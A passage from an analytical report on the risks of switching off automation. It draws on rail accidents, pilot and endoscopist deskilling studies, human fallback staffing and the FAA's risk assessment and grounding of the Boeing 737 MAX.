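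Controllers stopped the other trains nearby and told the operator to walk to the far end and drive back. The train derailed during that move, according to Trains' *BART train briefly headed on to wrong track prior to derailment*. Two cars left the rails, a fire broke out and nine people were injured. BART's own account, published in the Contra Costa Herald as *Investigation shows human error caused BART train derailment, fire* (2024), notes that the track there had recently been renewed and was in good condition.

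The control centre had asked for confirmation, as it should, but the confirmation came from the person who had done the work, so it repeated the mistake. Reading an instruction back over the radio catches a misheard word, but detecting a switch in the wrong position requires a second look at the track or an indicator that does not depend on what the first person believes. The harm occurred during the correction, which required another unfamiliar movement.

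How often people need to practise such procedures depends on how quickly their skills decay, but practice alone would not have given the controllers at Orinda an independent view of the switch.

### Protected and unprotected trains on the same line

A withdrawal often covers only some of the vehicles on a route. At Southall, the express ran under the same signalling as other trains, although it had lost the protection that most of them had. The freight train could cross in front of it because a red signal was supposed to stop the express. Relying on that signal was much less safe when the express driver would get no warning in the cab.

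On the line to Santiago, the regional trains also carried ETCS equipment, while Renfe's trains from Madrid ran under ASFA. The written speed limits covered both. Every train relied on its driver to obey the limit at Angrois, but over most of the route the same lapse could have had different results depending on the train's equipment.

Running manual and automatic vehicles together also changes how they behave towards each other. The Washington collision involved a manually driven train and an automatic one, though the track circuit caused it. Automatic systems and timetables are based on assumptions about how fast the vehicle in front will move and where it will stop, and a human driver may not keep to them. An operator that withdraws automation from part of a fleet therefore has to leave more room around the manually driven vehicles and tell everyone who directs traffic which ones they are.

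### Two interim measures that held

BART had its first serious failure three weeks after it opened. On 2 October 1972, a train overran the terminus at Fremont and hit a sandpile. A faulty crystal oscillator in the automatic driving equipment had given it the wrong speed command, according to Friedlander (1975) in *Fixing BART*. The investigations that followed also found that several circuits in the train detection system could fail at once, and the train control system needed redesign before full operation (Friedlander, *Bigger bugs in Bart?*).

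BART kept using automatic driving but no longer relied on the detection equipment alone to keep trains apart. The central computer held trains back to keep them at least one station apart, about two miles on average. This was more a restriction than a withdrawal to human operation. It suited the fault because, if the track circuits failed to detect a train, the next one would still be far behind.

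This reduced capacity, because trains could not run close together and the computer's rule did not allow trains in both directions to share one track around an obstruction. When the control equipment on one train broke down, the whole line slowed until staff had moved that train out of the way. Meanwhile, engineers designed a backup that treats a stretch of track as occupied until the train appears in the next one, so that the system cannot lose a train between two circuits. Washington's system later failed to detect a train in this way.

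BART kept the old control system for decades, and in May 2025 a failure in it closed the network (Richmondside, *Outdated control system caused BART shutdown*, 2025). A full stop strands passengers, but it avoids moving trains on spoken instructions.

Yokohama's Seaside Line, in Japan, returned to human drivers after an accident. On 1 June 2019, one of its driverless trains left the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers about 25 metres away, injuring more than a dozen passengers. A broken wire had cut off the signal that set the motors' direction, so they kept running in the previous direction. The line closed for three days and reopened on 4 June with a driver on every train. Automatic operation resumed on 31 August, after the company changed the circuits so that a train would not start without the direction signal.

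In this case a driver was a good safeguard against the known fault, since anyone in the cab notices at once that a train is moving backwards. The driver has little time, though, because a train accelerating at an ordinary rate covers 25 metres in about seven seconds, and the driver has to react and stop it within that distance. It also helped that the line is short and has its own track with no other traffic, and that all its trains changed to manual driving together, so nobody had to manage a mix of manual and automatic trains. The company ran fewer trains at first, which meant longer waits for passengers but gave drivers more room.

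Both operators had a reasonably clear idea of the fault before they chose the measure, and both accepted a slower service. In Shanghai, staff tried to keep trains moving within an hour of losing the signals. The Yokohama company also made its return to driverless running conditional on a specific repair, and it returned in three months, far sooner than Washington.

### How often does this happen?

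These cases cannot be used to estimate an accident rate, because collisions lead to official investigations, trials and news reports, while a train that completes its journey with a safeguard switched off leaves at most an entry in a maintenance log. A list of known accidents will therefore make manual working look more dangerous than it is. Even Yokohama's uneventful summer is on record mainly because of the crash before it.

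In 2012, an average of 26 long-distance trains a week used the line where the Santiago derailment later happened. If that number held, Renfe ran about 1,400 journeys with ETCS off before the derailment, about half of them towards the curve at Angrois. The commission knew of no earlier accident or incident there. After about 700 safe approaches, a manager could easily have concluded that running with ETCS off was safe.

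That record would have been weak evidence. If the true risk were one derailment in every 1,000 approaches, which no railway would accept, 700 approaches in a row would still have about an even chance of passing without one. Near misses would be better evidence. A driver who brakes ten seconds late for the curve and gets round it has shown the same weakness as one who derails, and the train's recorder captures the late braking. An operator that has switched off a safeguard can count late braking, missed signals and wrong confirmations per journey from the first day.

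## Can the people who would take over still do the work?

Late braking and missed signals show how well staff cope after the automation is off. Before switching it off, an operator needs to know whether its staff can still do the work and whether there are enough of them.

### Why the person on standby gets the hardest work

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why operators' competence fades. It is mainly about automated industrial plants. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

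Operators who only watch a process get no practice at controlling it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years supervising may have lost this skill. After taking over, an operator in this position also has trouble interpreting the instruments, because an odd reading could come from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction.

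Knowledge of the process also fades when people don't use it often. They learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result, so a classroom course is a poor substitute. To take over, they also need a picture of what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes beforehand to build one.

By the time a person takes over, something has usually gone wrong. They need to take unusual actions, which requires more skill and a lighter workload than average, but the automation has left them with less skill and a heavier workload.

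Bainbridge was considering takeovers that last seconds or minutes. In a withdrawal lasting weeks, staff have time to rebuild their understanding of the work, and they get practice because they handle the routine cases as well as the hard ones. But they also have to handle the full volume every day, and the mistakes they make while relearning affect patients or passengers.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

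Airline pilots provide some of the best evidence, because researchers can safely turn off their automation in a flight simulator and record every error. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, who had flown an average of 17,844 hours. The pilots flew arrivals, approaches and abandoned landings with different amounts of automation. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

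Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to move the controls, switched off. The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were still mostly intact, but they had much more trouble when the researchers took away the computer that tracks the route or disabled the warnings that identify a failed instrument.

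| Task without the usual automation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Holding the assigned course on arrival, flying by hand | 1 of 48 assignments |
| Tuning the radio beacon used for navigation | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 pilots |
| Comparing a faulty altimeter with the working ones | 5 of 16 pilots did not |

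Nearly all the pilots could still operate the old navigation equipment, but many failed to keep checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next. In another test, the researchers made all the airspeed readings wrong. Every pilot said something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen then lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

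Partial automation sometimes gave worse results than none. During abandoned landings, pilots steering by hand missed 12 of 32 speed targets with the automatic throttle and flight director on, but two of 32 with both off. The numbers are small, but they give an operator planning a restriction a reason not to assume that people will do better the more automation it leaves on.

The errors do not prove that the 16 pilots' skills had declined, because Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who fly without automation, and nobody had tested the 16 earlier in their careers. In 1971 Mengelkoch and two colleagues did measure change over time, by training pilots to proficiency, stopping them flying for four months and testing them again. Hand-eye skills held up surprisingly well, but the pilots had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and keeping track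 of their position.

Precise hand control also depends on practice. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots, both captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets, fly an approach by hand using only the basic instruments. The long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, strayed further from the ideal path. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or time since flight school.

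Pilots with little recent practice can fall short of the standard for a licence test. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours but only 3.4 landings in the previous month, while the first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings. Seven captains and two first officers strayed outside the limits that a licence test allows. The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so practice may not explain the whole difference. The 2016 study included both ranks on both fleets, and the fleet mattered most.

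These results are consistent with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. A long-haul pilot can fly less precisely than a short-haul one and still be safe. Casner's pilots were also volunteers, and good pilots may be more likely to volunteer.

An operator can therefore learn little from watching staff do the visible part of a task. A pharmacist may still fill in an approval form quickly but no longer think to ask what else the patient is taking. Asking people whether they feel ready is not enough either. In *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), 30 airline pilots flew basic manoeuvres below the standard for their licence, and according to Haslbeck and colleagues they had rated their skills higher than their performance.

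### Did doctors lose skill after using AI?

The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a specialist called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Four Polish clinics introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 and used it on randomly assigned days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of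 experience on average.

This observational study had no comparison group of doctors who continued without AI, so other changes during those months could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which gave the clinics room for more patients from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies they performed rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload could have caused the fall.

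The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. The fall was about as large after adjusting for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgement, lists further objections from the medical literature. The study had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera. The number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

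Two of the study's figures also make a loss of ability less likely. The doctors did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, so they were still practising without it. When the AI was on, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the earlier 28.4 per cent. If the software helps at all, this suggests that something else was lowering detection whether or not the AI was on, such as a different mix of patients or more hurried appointments.

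Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused without it. That could happen much faster than forgetting a skill, and might also wear off faster.

A Norwegian trial more closely resembles a real withdrawal. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

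| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, on alternate days | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | not measured |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | not measured | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | not measured | 36.3% |

The rate at which the experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps barely changed. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, and when it was removed, their rate returned to about its original level, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

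This is reassuring but imprecise. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer after the AI was removed. The less experienced group had also gained well over a year of general experience since the trial began, which could hide a loss of skill.

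Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The harm may therefore disappear after the AI is withdrawn. If so, withdrawing a system completely could be safer than switching it on and off from day to day, although no study has compared the two directly.

Relying on AI can quickly affect how well people work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants fraction problems and let a random group use a chatbot, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57 per cent of the remaining problems, while those who had worked alone solved 74 per cent. The comparison was unfair because the researchers excluded people who had solved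 too few of the earlier problems, and the chatbot had helped weak participants pass. A second experiment used a test at the start to exclude weak participants, and the gap shrank, with the chatbot group solving 71 per cent and the others 77 per cent.

A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget fractions, so lost skill does not explain the results. Participants who had mostly asked the chatbot for answers did worst, at 65 per cent, and skipped more problems, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as those who had worked alone. People chose how to use the chatbot, so this last comparison does not prove that their choice caused the difference. The participants also lost nothing by giving up, unlike a nurse or a bank clerk. Still, an operator should expect some staff to be slow and discouraged on the first day of a withdrawal, even if their skills are intact.

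Evidence from other medical work is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), staff who used an AI tool to plan radiation treatment said their own planning and checking had become less sharp. One physicist admitted to self-doubt even when disagreeing with the tool. Nobody tested these impressions, but staff who doubt themselves are less likely to notice when a system needs switching off.

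### Skills that people never learned

Bainbridge also foresaw that manual skills would be lost between generations. The first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running them by hand, which later generations could not be expected to have. People who never had those skills need full training rather than the refresher that may be enough for someone who has lost them, and full training is hard to provide during an incident.

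*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an early test in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, about half of them, chosen at random, with AI assistance. Developers with AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards and those without it 67 per cent, according to a summary published by the AI company Anthropic. Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest in debugging (finding out why code fails), the skill people would need most if they had to take over from an AI system.

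The Next Web's *Never-skilling* reports that the developers with high scores in the trial asked conceptual questions or wanted explanations along with the code, while those with low scores let the assistant do the whole task or the debugging. The trial measured learning over a single short task, so it cannot show what happens over a career.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for signs of AI use in their practice. Users with stronger signs improved more slowly, except those who appeared in the records of two major competitions. The study has no direct measure of AI use, and people who were improving slowly anyway may have turned to AI. The exception suggests that strong programmers use AI to practise more, rather than as a substitute for practice as others do.

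AI can also help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that trainees who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better than those trained conventionally. The retrospective study covered only six endoscopists. In colonoscopy, though, the trainee still handles the instrument and looks at every image, while a developer can hand the entire task to AI.

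Knowing when each person joined therefore helps an operator judge how many could take over. If the AI system was introduced four years ago, anyone who has joined since may never have done the job without it. The team can stay the same size while the number of people who could take over falls by half.

### What keeps a skill alive?

Regular practice is the obvious remedy, and aviation already requires it. Casner and colleagues note that pilots can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but they lose the right to fly by instruments after six months. The instrument rule is stricter because instrument flying depends more on the mental skills that fade sooner.

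Practice has to include the skills that fade. Many pilots turn off the autopilot to practise but leave on the flight director, which shows them how to steer, and Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps their instrument skills sharp. Similarly, a claims handler who signs off an AI system's decisions all day is not practising how to decide claims.

Simulators let people practise rare events without risk. Bainbridge thought a very simple one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that training fast reactions needed an accurate and expensive one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. Casner's results support her caution. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, but they handled the three failures no better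 than the others, possibly because their training repeated a few familiar faults.

Simulator sessions do not fully replace daily work. The long-haul captains and short-haul first officers in the study by Haslbeck and colleagues each had four simulator events a year, but the captains still flew less precisely. Their recent sessions had concentrated on decisions rather than hand flying, so the content of the sessions may have mattered more than the number.

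A third remedy is to rotate people through work without automation. Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest letting pilots fly both long-haul and short-haul routes, or move between them more often. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, adds that pilots who have done a lot of hand flying in small private aircraft often bring stronger manual skills to an automated cockpit. Bainbridge's simpler proposal was a short period of manual control in every shift.

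Organisations that use AI could copy this by sending a random share of cases to staff who work without the system. This would give staff practice and keep the human baseline up to date, because the operator could compare results with and without the system every month. However, the doctors in the Polish study did nearly half their examinations without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If reliance on AI caused the drop, regular practice did not prevent it.

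The Next Web describes a proposal from medical education in which trainees would first become competent without AI, then learn when to distrust it, and only then use it under supervision. The proposal is based on learning theory, and there is no direct evidence for it yet from medical training.

How fast a lost skill returns is the least certain part. The pilot studies suggest that a few weeks of frequent flying make a difference, because recent landings predicted performance better than career experience. But they compared different pilots at one moment rather than measuring how long-haul pilots recovered after moving to short-haul work. The Norwegian trial averaged its results over the whole period after the removal, so a dip in the first days would hardly show. Until someone measures recovery directly, an operator should plan for slow, error-prone work at first and start people on easier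 cases where possible.

### How many people does the work need?

Even a fully competent team may be too small. Suppose each of the 300 pharmacies receives 60 repeat requests a day, and a practised pharmacist needs four minutes for each. Each branch then needs four extra hours of pharmacist time a day. A plan that provides exactly that much time will fail if the pharmacists are out of practice and need six minutes per request, because four hours will cover only 40 requests. Each branch will fall behind by 20 requests a day, and after 12 working days the chain will have 72,000 unanswered requests.

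A flight-planning failure in the UK on 28 August 2023 showed what happens when the gap is much larger. NATS, which runs most of the country's air traffic control, uses software to process the routes that airlines file. That morning the software received a plan containing two navigation points with the same name, thousands of miles apart, and could not work out which part of the route lay in UK airspace. It stopped rather than pass bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same software and received the same plan, so it stopped for the same reason.

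Staff could enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, while the software normally handled several hundred. Stored data kept traffic moving normally for the first few hours. After that, NATS limited the number of flights so that controllers would not have to handle aircraft without proper flight data. Engineers got the software working again in the afternoon, and the restrictions ended in the early evening. By then airlines had cancelled about 1,500 flights. The disruption lasted for days and affected more than 700,000 passengers.

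Better skills would have made little difference here. If 300 plans arrive each hour and staff can enter 60, the queue grows by 240 an hour, and keeping up would take about five times as many trained people and space for them to work. No company will keep such a team idle for years. NATS had a fallback that could protect safety and keep a small part of the traffic moving, and it accepted the cancellations. That can be a sensible choice if the operator has decided in advance which work goes first. Emergency flights, or patients about to run out of heart medicine, should go ahead of the rest.

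Operators can also shrink the team themselves. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. It said that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, reversed the cuts and accepted that the jobs were not redundant.

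The bank's case shows how easily a company can overestimate the work a new system has taken over. The bank discovered its mistake within weeks, when it could still offer people their jobs back. After a year it would have had to recruit and train replacements while customers waited. The case does not show how well a contact centre copes when its bot is switched off, because the bank kept the bot in use and no accident forced its decision.

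### When does a fallback count as a safeguard?

Companies often name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby argues that a human fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". It counts only if it has enough staff, if those people can still do the work without the AI, and if they use the fallback often enough to keep it usable. Shelby wants firms to test this by running the fallback, and to treat a failed test as a serious finding. A firm that failed would either rebuild the human team or plan on having no fallback.

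Shelby supports the argument with reasoning and invented examples rather than a count of failed fallbacks. The staffing condition hardly needs more evidence, because a queue grows whenever work arrives faster than people can do it. The studies of pilots support the competence condition well, though the colonoscopy results show that a few months with an AI system need not damage competence. The evidence that regular exercises preserve skill is weaker, because training with puzzling instruments seemed to help Casner's pilots very little.

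Exercises can also be used to find out what the fallback can do. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study in which knowledge workers went without AI for four days, starts from the idea that people's dependence on these tools becomes clear only when the tools suddenly disappear. It cites an internet outage in November 2025 that cut off ChatGPT along with many other services. Unlike that outage, an exercise can be scheduled for a day when extra staff are on hand.

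The pharmacy chain could switch its system off in ten branches on an ordinary Monday, with a second pharmacist checking every approval. By evening it would know how many requests each person can handle in an hour, how many errors the second check caught, and which branches had nobody who remembered the old procedure. Figures from a quiet Sunday would look better but be of little use when the chain has to switch the system off in all 300 branches at once.

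## How do aviation regulators decide to ground an aircraft?

When an aircraft shows a dangerous fault, its regulator, like the pharmacy chain, usually has to act before anyone fully understands the cause. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a written method for this. Its engineers estimate how many people the fault would kill if nobody corrected it, compare the result with guidelines, and advise how quickly airlines must act. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, exposed weaknesses in the method and in how the FAA used it.

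### Directives and equipment lists

An airworthiness directive is a legal order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. It can require an inspection, a repair or a change to the flight manual, and it can forbid flight until the work is done. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued by the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), states the European rule that nobody may operate an aircraft covered by a directive except as the directive requires.

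Most faults don't need a directive. An airline's minimum equipment list, which the regulator approves, specifies in advance which equipment may be out of order when an aircraft leaves, under what limits and for how long. For example, an airliner can often depart with a broken autopilot, but it must normally stay below 29,000 feet, because the airspace from there up to 41,000 feet requires automatic height-keeping. Flying lower burns more fuel, and the mechanics have a fixed number of days to make the repair. At Southall, by contrast, the rules let an express train run at normal speed with its warning system off.

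Regulators can shorten a list when they learn more about a fault. In October 2025 the FAA told operators of certain Airbus aircraft to revise their lists so that no aircraft departs while showing a landing-gear retraction fault, according to a summary by ARSA (2025), the repair stations' trade association.

### From a fault to an expected number of deaths

The FAA's method is the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which dates from 2011. The FAA published a draft of a new edition for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). Under the draft, *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, engineers multiply seven inputs. The values below are invented.

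| Input | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | How often the fault occurs per flight hour | 1 in 1 million |
| Utilisation | Hours each aircraft flies per day | 8 |
| Number of aircraft | All those that could develop the fault | 500 |
| Time | Days until the fleet retires | 9,125 (25 years) |
| Conditional probability | Chance that the fault leads to a crash | 1 in 100 |
| Fatal injury ratio | Deaths per person on board in such a crash | 0.8 |
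| Exposed occupants | Average number of seats, including crew | 180 |

The product of all seven is the fleet risk, the expected number of deaths if nobody acts. In the example, the fault is expected to occur about 36 times, causing 0.37 crashes and about 53 deaths.

Individual risk is the chance that one person on board dies in an hour of flight. It is calculated from only the frequency, the conditional probability and the fatal injury ratio, and here it is 8 in a billion. Fleet risk also depends on the number of aircraft, so it can be high for a large fleet even though each flight is very safe, and may be low for five aircraft with a defect so severe that nobody should board them. The FAA therefore has guidelines for both individual and fleet risk.

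| Measure | Guideline | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet risk if nobody acts | 3 deaths | Helps decide whether the fault is a safety issue |
| Individual risk if nobody acts | 1 in 10 million per flight hour | Helps decide whether the fault is a safety issue |
| Fleet risk until the repair is complete | 3 deaths, or 1 when the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airline accident | Limits how long the repair may take |
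| Individual risk until the repair is complete | 1 in 1 million per flight hour | Above this, consider urgent action and minimise passenger flights |
| Individual risk until the repair is complete | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour | Above this, no passenger flights for any period |

The 53 expected deaths in the example are far above the guideline of three, so the fault needs correcting, but the individual risk is low enough for the aircraft to keep flying in the meantime. Expected deaths would reach three after about 520 days, so the airlines should finish the repair before then. For aircraft with fewer than 150 people on board, the FAA uses the expected share of occupants killed rather than the number of deaths, so that a small aircraft does not look safe just because it has few seats.

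The calculation also covers flights with a known fault. Suppose an aircraft makes four flights a day, and its minimum equipment list allows it to fly for up to ten days with a broken part. On average it will make about 20 more flights before the repair, so each failure counts as roughly 21 flights at risk rather than one. If the list requires precautions, engineers calculate the risk on those flights separately.

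The FAA tells engineers to use a best estimate for each input and not to inflate figures as a precaution, because that would divert resources from worse problems. It also tells them to check the result against what has already happened. An internal panel, the Corrective Action Review Board, then makes the decision. The board should treat risk as the main consideration, but the guidelines do not require it to act.

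### Why the 737 MAX kept flying after the first crash

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia. The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The sensor was faulty, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down when it was not too high. Good Morning America reported that the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS.

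Eight days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to respond when the aircraft trims itself nose-down without a command. On 3 December its engineers completed a TARAM analysis, which the review board considered on 11 December. The staff of the Democratic majority on the House Transportation Committee later published the main figures in a highly critical report on Boeing and the FAA. The analysis assumed that:

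- the fleet would eventually number 4,800 aircraft;
- pilots had received the emergency directive, but Boeing had not corrected MCAS;
- one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake;
- a crash would kill everyone on board and some people on the ground.

The estimate was more than 15 further crashes and over 2,900 deaths. The committee says this estimate covers 30 years and Good Morning America says about 45, perhaps because one figure is the life of a single aircraft and the other is the life of the whole fleet.

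The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying because it regarded the emergency directive as enough protection until Boeing replaced the software, which the FAA expected by July 2019. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that pilots are part of the system and the FAA relies on them to do certain things. In February 2019, FAA officials described the Lion Air crash to the committee's chairman as a "one-off".

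In December 2019 Stephen Dickson, by then the FAA's administrator, testified that the agency had not known the root cause at the time of the analysis. He later acknowledged in writing that the agency had known about the faulty sensor and the role of MCAS after the Lion Air crash. The FAA therefore knew enough to identify the fault and was relying on pilots to contain it.

The figure of 15 crashes covers 30 years and 4,800 aircraft, thousands of them not yet built. The risk before July was much smaller. Fifteen crashes over that period is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying from mid-December to July would add up to some 250 aircraft-years, which makes the chance of another crash about 1 in 40. A manager could find that tolerable for a few months, but at nearly 200 deaths per crash, it means about five expected deaths, more than the 2025 draft allows during a repair.

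### Three days in March 2019

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off. This accident and an earlier MAX crash killed 346 people in total. Between the crashes, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387.

The FAA announced on 11 March that the 737 MAX could continue to fly, because the agency had no data to draw conclusions from. By the next day, regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had grounded it. That evening the FAA's acting administrator said its review showed "no systemic performance issues" and gave no basis for a grounding.

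On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials the flight paths of the two aircraft, one laid over the other, and the paths were similar. Investigators at the crash site had also found a part showing that the wing flaps were retracted, and MCAS works only when they are. Bahrami went to the acting administrator's office and told him that they needed to ground the fleet. The FAA issued the order at 3 p.m., before the flight recorders had been read, and also cited newly refined satellite data.

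Two accounts of a 2023 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general differ on why the FAA delayed grounding the 737 Max. Flying's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* reports that engineers noticed similarities between the two crashes, estimated a high risk of another and urged an immediate grounding, but senior officials chose to wait for more detailed data. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* reports that the FAA was waiting to obtain and interpret that data and did not override an internal recommendation. On either account, the FAA required evidence that the crashes had the same cause before it would ground the aircraft, whereas other regulators grounded it until someone could show that the causes were different.

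The FAA acted faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX over Portland, Oregon. The agency says it grounded 171 aircraft within hours. Several weeks later, it approved an inspection that each aircraft had to pass before returning to service.

### The conditions for return

The FAA lifted the 2019 grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. Before an aircraft could carry passengers again, its airline had to:

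- install new flight-control software, in which MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls;
- install display software that warns pilots when the two sensors disagree;
- move wiring that ran too close together;
- add new emergency procedures to the flight manual;
- test the sensors and make a flight without passengers;
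- give its pilots new training, including time in a simulator.

The FAA also inspected each newly built aircraft itself instead of leaving this to Boeing.

Some of these conditions had little to do with the two crashes. While the 737 MAX was grounded, engineers found about a dozen places where wires were too close together, and a separate computer fault that could also move the stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS controlled, without a command. In January 2020 the flight computers of a test aircraft failed to start properly with the new software, which had worked in simulators. An operator planning a withdrawal around the repair of one known fault should expect the investigation to find others.

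Training was another bottleneck because there were only 34 full-motion 737 MAX simulators in the world in January 2020. Southwest Airlines had three for nearly 10,000 pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest that its pilots could move to the new aircraft without simulator training, and had agreed to pay $1 million per aircraft if they could not fly the old and new models interchangeably. This gave Boeing a financial reason to believe that pilots would cope with MCAS.

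Pilots' reaction times were still in dispute when the FAA ran tests for the 737 MAX's return to service. Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure.

### Was the formula at fault?

In December 2018, the formula gave an expected 2,900 deaths, almost a thousand times the guideline of three. The FAA concluded that MCAS needed a new design. But the formula could not correct for a poor estimate of how pilots would respond.

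How urgent the case appeared depended largely on that estimate. If each aircraft flew about nine hours a day, the published figures imply an individual risk of roughly 3 in 100 million per flight hour, about 30 times below the level for urgent action. The risk rises in proportion to the share of pilots who fail, so it would have reached that level if about one in three had failed, rather than one in 100.

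The FAA had little evidence for its estimate that one in 100 pilots would fail to respond correctly to a failure of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure, while FAA guidance assumed pilots would respond within four. He judged that the result would have been catastrophic. The House committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. One slow response was not enough to establish a failure rate, but it was a strong reason to test more pilots.

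The FAA could also have checked its estimate against the aircraft's crash record. About 240 of the aircraft were flying before the Lion Air crash, none for more than about 18 months. At the estimated rate, fewer than 0.04 crashes would have been expected in that time, but there had already been one. The FAA could have replied that the emergency directive had since told pilots what to do, but it would then have needed evidence that a written reminder worked. According to AVweb, one of the problems the inspector general found was a lack of quantifiable data on human performance.

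The FAA also made poor use of the result, an estimate of 15 crashes that may have gone no further than a regional review board. Bahrami told the House committee's staff that he did not know the details of the analysis. The committee asked which senior officials had seen it, and the FAA did not answer.

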